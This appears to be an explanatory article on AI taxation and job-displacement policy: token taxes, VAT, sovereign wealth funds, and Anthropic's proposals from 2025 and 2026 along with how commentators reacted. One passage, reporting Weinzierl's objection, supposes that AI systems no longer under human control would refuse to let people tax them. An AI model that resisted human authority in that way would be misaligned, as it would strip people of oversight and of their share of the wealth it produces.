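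The argument changes in the second stage, when AI systems use much of what the economy produces. A company run by AI might spend all its earnings on more data centres and power plants. It would pay no wages, report little profit and sell little to human consumers, so a token tax on final users would miss most of its activity. Taxing its hardware would slow its growth, but might be the only way for people to share in the wealth. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%.

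Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that the second stage would require such a new approach. If humans were in charge, he argues, they could extend the taxes on capital that most countries already have, and losing some investment would matter little in a very rich economy. If humans were not in charge, he sees no reason why AI systems would let them collect a tax. This second point is a serious problem for the harvesting model, which assumes that humans would have the power to tax.

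Another reason to tax AI in the first stage is to influence how companies use it. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxing technologies that replace workers can push companies towards ones that make workers more productive. This works only while human labour is still valuable. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that governments should begin taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones. Governments could watch for this, although people may consider such a move long before it appears in employment statistics.

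Amodei proposed a simpler tax in his May 2025 interview with Axios. AI companies would give the government perhaps 3% of their revenue from model use, to be redistributed. A company with revenue of, say, $17 billion a quarter would pay $510 million a quarter, or about $2 billion a year. That is nearly three times the proposed budget for adjustment assistance, and enough for about 200,000 training grants of $10,000.

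Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. At 3%, the tax would raise $1 trillion in a year only if AI companies had revenue of about $33 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces today. The tax could pay for targeted programmes, but it could not replace income tax in the near future.

Amodei's version would also tax sales to businesses, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. Taxing those sales distorts how businesses work, but exempting them means the tax raises much less. If consumers accounted for a fifth of the example company's revenue, the exemption would cut the yield from $2 billion to about $400 million a year, less than the assistance budget.

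Collecting the tax would also be difficult. AI developers could underreport their token counts, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts against their own records. The number of tokens in a text varies by model and language. A company could escape the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. Taxing the customer's bill instead, as Irwin and colleagues also suggest, would avoid some of the counting problems but would not reach companies that run their own models.

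Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to computing operations for measuring AI's economic value. If a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, a tax on computation raises half as much, while a fixed charge per token raises the same amount. A percentage tax on the customer's bill would lack this advantage, because revenue would fall whenever the developer cut its prices. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed in The American Prospect to measure both tokens and computing power so that companies could not manipulate the count. This would make the tax harder to avoid, but it would also discourage investment, which Korinek and Lockwood want to prevent.

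### Ideas for fast disruption

Faster growth would not solve governments' money problems if the gains went to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI moderately raised productivity growth and the richest fifth of households received the gains as both pay and capital income, AI could reduce US federal debt after 30 years by 49% of annual output. Doubling the productivity boost but sending all the gains to capital produced the same reduction, because the US taxes capital income more lightly than pay. If the richest fifth had received the gains from the doubled boost partly as pay, the reduction would have been 94%.

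One response is a value-added tax (VAT), which all 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development except the United States already have. With a 10% VAT, a mill that sells flour for $40 adds $4 in tax. A bakery that turns the flour into $100 worth of bread charges its customers $10 in tax, subtracts the $4 it paid the mill and sends the government $6. The bakery needs the mill's invoice to claim the $4, so the mill cannot easily hide the sale. This is why Horton, of Anthropic's council, calls the tax partly self-enforcing.

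Horton also calls a VAT non-distortionary, which goes too far. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. It therefore reduces the reward for working, as an income tax does, but does not discourage saving. Its main advantage in a fast scenario is that it also taxes people who live on capital income when they spend it. The usual objection is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income, and so pay a larger share of it in VAT. To offset this, a government could return some of the revenue as equal payments to everyone, or exempt a moderate amount of spending.

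Gamage's second proposal was a low-rate annual tax on the value of businesses, alongside the tax on their profits. He compares the two to the fees of an investment manager, who charges a small percentage of the assets and a share of the gains. Suppose a company worth $50 billion reports a profit of $500 million. A 21% tax on its profit raises $105 million, and a 0.2% tax on its value raises $100 million. If the company uses accounting methods to cut its reported profit to $100 million, the tax on its profit falls to $21 million, but the tax on its value does not change.

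This would be useful against companies good at hiding profits. But it requires a reliable valuation, which is hard to get for a private company whose shares rarely trade. A young company would also have to pay in years when it made a loss. In the first stage of Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, a tax on ordinary returns to capital would discourage investment, so they would use it only if consumption taxes could not raise enough. The US Constitution may also prevent a federal wealth tax.

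The remaining idea is for governments to own part of the AI industry through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money and can pay the returns to citizens. In work for the Centre for British Progress, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy proposed a related "AI Bond" for the United Kingdom. The bond would invest in the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on and spread the returns across the country, even if research jobs remained concentrated in cities such as London. These two aims could conflict, because the investments that most helped Britain's AI industry might not earn the highest returns.

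Dynan and colleagues see some advantages of public ownership over taxes. Companies try to reduce their tax bills but want to increase what they pay their owners. It may also be harder for a later government to give up shares than to cut a tax rate. But a government that borrows to buy shares could lose money and still owe the debt. Officials might use the fund to favour certain companies, and much of AI's value may arise in private companies before the public can buy their shares. Share prices also already include the profits that investors expect, so the fund would earn unusually high returns only if AI did better than expected.

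A sovereign wealth fund fits poorly under fast disruption, where Anthropic placed it, because shares in successful AI companies would probably be expensive by the time job losses were dramatic. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among the preparations to make before AI displaces much labour. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases now, or passing a law that would begin them automatically if capital's share of income rose above a set level. They would also allow a trigger for adjustment assistance, based on persistently high unemployment. A trigger would let Congress avoid a debate in the middle of a crisis, but one tied to unemployment could miss the early damage if employers responded to AI by hiring fewer young people.

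## How commentators received the ideas, and what Anthropic proposed next

Major news organisations appear to have largely ignored the October post, although Amodei's forecast had made headlines in May. AI News summarised it in *Anthropic Shares Policy Ideas to Prepare for AI-Driven Economic Shifts*, but most people who discussed it in any depth already followed AI policy closely. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) suggests one reason for the limited attention: with unemployment low and the economy strong, US policymakers barely considered AI's effects on workers until 2026.

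### The first responses

The Windfall Trust, which publishes a newsletter on AI economics, gave the most considered response. Its *Brief #1* described the nine ideas as a broad exploration in a field with few concrete proposals and no consensus. It called Anthropic's work a first step into questions that most researchers had yet to tackle. The trust was only partly independent, because Suchet Mittal, who helped develop the post's adjustment assistance idea, also contributed to that issue.

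American Compass, which had a more direct interest, recommended the post to its readers and reprinted the section on its own training grant proposal, but none of the other eight ideas.

The trust reported that Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, would also have included unemployment insurance, the earned income tax credit and some reward for contributions outside formal employment. Unemployment insurance was the most surprising omission, since it already exists. The earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid American workers, could help a laid-off designer who took a job in a shop, but not one who found no work. A reward for unpaid contributions, such as caring for a relative, might help the designer without a job.

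### Objections to the post

The sharpest criticism came from anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One asked how seriously anyone would take a proposal on car pollution from Volkswagen. Another replied that carmakers had more or less written the European Union's emission rules, and blamed those rules for the spread of diesel cars. A third defended Anthropic, arguing that Volkswagen's proposal would deserve a hearing if its competitors denied that cars were dangerous and its critics denied that cars were useful. The same person asked for a similar analysis from a group with less at stake, which Dynan and colleagues have since provided.

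The Volkswagen comparison is also imprecise, because outsiders developed most of the October ideas. But Anthropic chose which speakers to invite and which proposals to feature, so its interests could still have affected what it left out. Apart from taxes, the post contained nothing that would limit how fast employers replaced workers.

Some commenters were struck that an AI company was discussing higher taxes on AI companies. One suspected a self-interested motive, arguing that large firms like somewhat excessive taxes and regulation because governments are easier to handle than small competitors. That argument is plausible for licences and audits, which cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. It is less convincing for a token tax, since a competitor with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would owe about a tenth as much.

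David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a much more prominent accusation of self-interest that month, saying Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described his fears about increasingly capable AI, not to the post. Clark replied that Anthropic wanted simple federal transparency rules that spared start-ups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the accusation in *AI #138 Part 2*, noting that the essay mainly asked AI companies to listen to the public's concerns.

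Another objection was that the post committed Anthropic to nothing. One Hacker News commenter dismissed it as easy publicity that made AI seem more legitimate and urgent. Anthropic could certainly associate itself with generous policies without lobbying for them. But if the Windfall Trust was right about the lack of consensus, Anthropic had good reason not to favour particular policies yet.

A third commenter wondered what workers should retrain to do if AI could soon handle nearly everything except physical tasks, and suggested that even a plumber's expertise might lose its value if an untrained person could follow instructions on a screen. Someone else replied that AI cannot bear legal responsibility, that it needs people to supply information about their circumstances, and that customers will expect more as AI improves. The third commenter's objection is weaker against the training grant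 from American Compass than against retraining in general, because the grant would pay employers to create jobs, though it would not guarantee that those jobs lasted.

The Windfall Trust's newsletter described a theory by Philip Trammell of Stanford that automation has little effect until AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. If so, job losses would arrive later than expected but more suddenly. Retraining would be a poor response to such a shock, and governments would need to strengthen the safety net before they saw many layoffs.

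### Tax specialists on taxing AI

Tax specialists have said more about taxing AI in general than about Anthropic's post. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Lee Lockwood, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and the tax policy analyst Sean Bray agreed that consumption taxes could replace revenue lost from taxes on work. Lockwood was open to a token tax, but Bray thought a special tax on AI would hurt innovation. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes a similar case against a compute tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). It argues that the tax would slow the productivity gains AI could bring, when forecasters expect US productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035.

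In October, Anthropic gave two reasons to consider such taxes: to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers, and to raise revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that these aims conflict. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI. A 10% tax that cuts pre-tax spending to $95 billion raises $9.5 billion. A 50% tax that cuts it to $20 billion slows AI far more, but raises only $10 billion. A government would have to decide which aim mattered more.

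Anthropic's Peter McCrory emphasised the first aim at a Harvard event in September 2026. Zhao Ying (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that McCrory compared a token tax to a carbon or tobacco tax because it could discourage excessive use of AI.

### The June 2026 framework

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic published US policy recommendations in its own name. Anthropic (2026) grouped them into tiers by the severity of job losses, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Tier 1 begins at about 5%, close to the actual rate of 4.3%. Tier 2 is for unemployment of about 10%, and Tier 3 is for unemployment above historical peaks, which Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* took to mean above the 25% of 1933.

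| Policy | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training grants | Nearly all scenarios | Tier 1, for programmes linked to employers |
| Tax breaks for training and retention | Nearly all scenarios | Tier 1, as credits for keeping and redeploying workers |
| Closing corporate tax loopholes | Nearly all scenarios | Dropped |
| Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Nearly all scenarios | Dropped |
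| Adjustment assistance | Moderate disruption | Tier 2, for workers in badly affected industries |
| Token and compute taxes | Moderate disruption | Tier 3, as a possibility |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Fast disruption | Tier 3, as a possibility |
| Value-added tax | Fast disruption | Tier 3, as a possible consumption tax |
| Business wealth tax | Fast disruption | Dropped |
| Capital accounts | Absent | Tier 1 |
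| Wage insurance | Absent as a separate idea | Tier 1 |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | Absent | Tier 2 |

Anthropic's main proposal for Tier 1 was to expand the investment accounts that the federal government had begun opening for newborns. Anthropic wanted to extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could spend the money on retraining or moving for work, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds.

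Such accounts take a long time to become useful. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,630 in ten years but only $1,216 in four. Anthropic acknowledged that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought they were a roundabout way to redistribute income and wrote, "If you want to tax, tax," though he preferred giving shares to individuals over giving them to the government.

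For Tier 2, Anthropic's priority was unemployment insurance, which Jacobs had noted was missing from the October post. A federal programme from 1970 already extends payments when a state's unemployment is high, but the extensions often start late and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic proposed making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It also wanted governments to replace old computer systems, since some states had taken months to deliver emergency payments during the pandemic. Mowshowitz worried that longer benefits would discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cited research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found little such effect, though the concern could matter more if jobs were plentiful.

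The framework is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic would only support policies that suited it. It left out faster permits, the October idea that would have benefited Anthropic most directly, and called for AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how customers use their models and how this affects workers. Anthropic also wrote that at Tier 2 it would support regulations and incentives to slow the displacement of workers, if they applied to all firms. Those measures could reduce its sales, but offering to support them costs Anthropic nothing while unemployment stays near 4%.

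Anthropic became more cautious about taxes, however. In October it had discussed token and compute taxes as responses to moderate disruption. In June it listed them only as possibilities for Tier 3, for which it said it was not ready to advocate specific policies. If the tiers are read literally, Anthropic would not consider the tax Amodei suggested in 2025 even at 20% unemployment, the top of the forecast he gave in the same interview.

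Anthropic partly conceded the objection to retraining. It called the evidence on traditional government programmes mixed and favoured shorter ones that prepare people for jobs with specific employers. It also wrote that if AI replaced human labour across most of the economy, retraining and help finding jobs might not restore full employment. Mowshowitz thought the evidence on training grants was negative and that the grants mainly served to make people feel that someone was doing something.

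### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's spending

In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that society should accept some inefficiency to slow job losses, because AI's productivity gains would probably make up for it. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he expected many people to need long-term income support. Governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising taxes on capital gains. He thought finding meaning without work was ultimately a more important problem than income, but that policy could only give people time to solve it.

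Mowshowitz thought Amodei's proposals didn't match his predictions. Amodei expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive tasks, perhaps within a year or two, but most of his measures would suit a much less powerful technology. The framework had a narrower aim than the essay, because Anthropic designed its recommendations for AI that already existed or would arrive within about a year. That makes them easier to evaluate, but Congress could easily take longer than a year to pass them.

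Anthropic also committed $350 million of its own money, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Of this, $200 million would go to the Economic Futures Research Fund for large trials and evaluations of promising policies. The other $150 million would pay for a national fellowship in which people early in their careers help communities benefit from AI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, found few details about the research fund at the launch.

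The fund could pay for the long trials that the small grants of 2025 could not. But the money is for research and fellowships, not for supporting people who lose their jobs. The full $350 million is half of what Trade Adjustment Assistance cost in a typical year. Anthropic said it was willing to help fund the policies it recommended, but did not say how much it would pay. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* concluded that the government would bear most of the cost.

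The trust suggested that Anthropic could show it was serious by giving the public some of its shares at its initial public offering. Anthropic had announced that it was moving towards an offering but had not promised the public any shares. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion that week, so a 1% stake would have been worth almost $10 billion.

Others were already discussing public ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a fund that would hold shares in AI companies. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* reports that on 18 June Sanders introduced a bill based on a proposed tax that AI companies would pay in equity. The public would gain a say in running the companies and a share of their profits. The capital accounts Anthropic proposed could also hold AI shares, but its framework would not require Anthropic to give any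 away.

### The unemployment trigger

The Windfall Trust also doubted that the unemployment rate was the best trigger, because it may rise too late if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. The trust suggested watching hiring and the share of people in the labour force. Tracking these would also draw attention to a weakness of retention credits, which protect people who already have jobs but do little for those trying to get their first one.

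Anthropic advised governments to monitor labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share alongside unemployment. But it set no thresholds for these other measures, so it is unclear whether a sharp fall in hiring could trigger Tier 2 by itself. It is also hard to tell from the unemployment rate why people are out of work. The rate passed 10% in 2009 after a financial crisis, and a similar crisis today could push it to the Tier 2 threshold even if AI had displaced few people.

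### The September 2026 scenario model

In September 2026 Anthropic released an interactive model of how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. Users choose how capable AI becomes, how quickly firms adopt it, whether it assists or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find new jobs. In one extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

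If everyone without a new job kept looking, unemployment would rise by at least seven percentage points, to about 11%. Even if none of them found work, the rate would be about 18%, still well below the 1933 peak. Yet McCrory said at Harvard that labour's share of income could fall from 60% to about 45% in an extreme case. Governments could therefore lose much of their revenue from taxes on work long before unemployment reached Tier 3, where Anthropic would begin to consider new taxes.

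Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) explains that Anthropic's model calculates output from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether people can afford to buy it. If thousands of office workers lose their jobs and stop eating out, waiters may lose theirs too, even though AI cannot serve tables. The model leaves out this effect and may therefore understate the damage from rapid job losses. It also leaves out business cycles, disruption in financial markets and possible catastrophes.

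Anthropic also excluded policy responses from the model. Unemployment insurance could keep some of those waiters in work by giving laid-off customers money to spend, but the model cannot show this benefit or compare it with the benefits of wage insurance or a training grant.

Anthropic may have some influence over whether AI assists or replaces workers, which is one of the model's assumptions. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that McCrory said his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards assisting workers, but that he did not yet know if this was possible.
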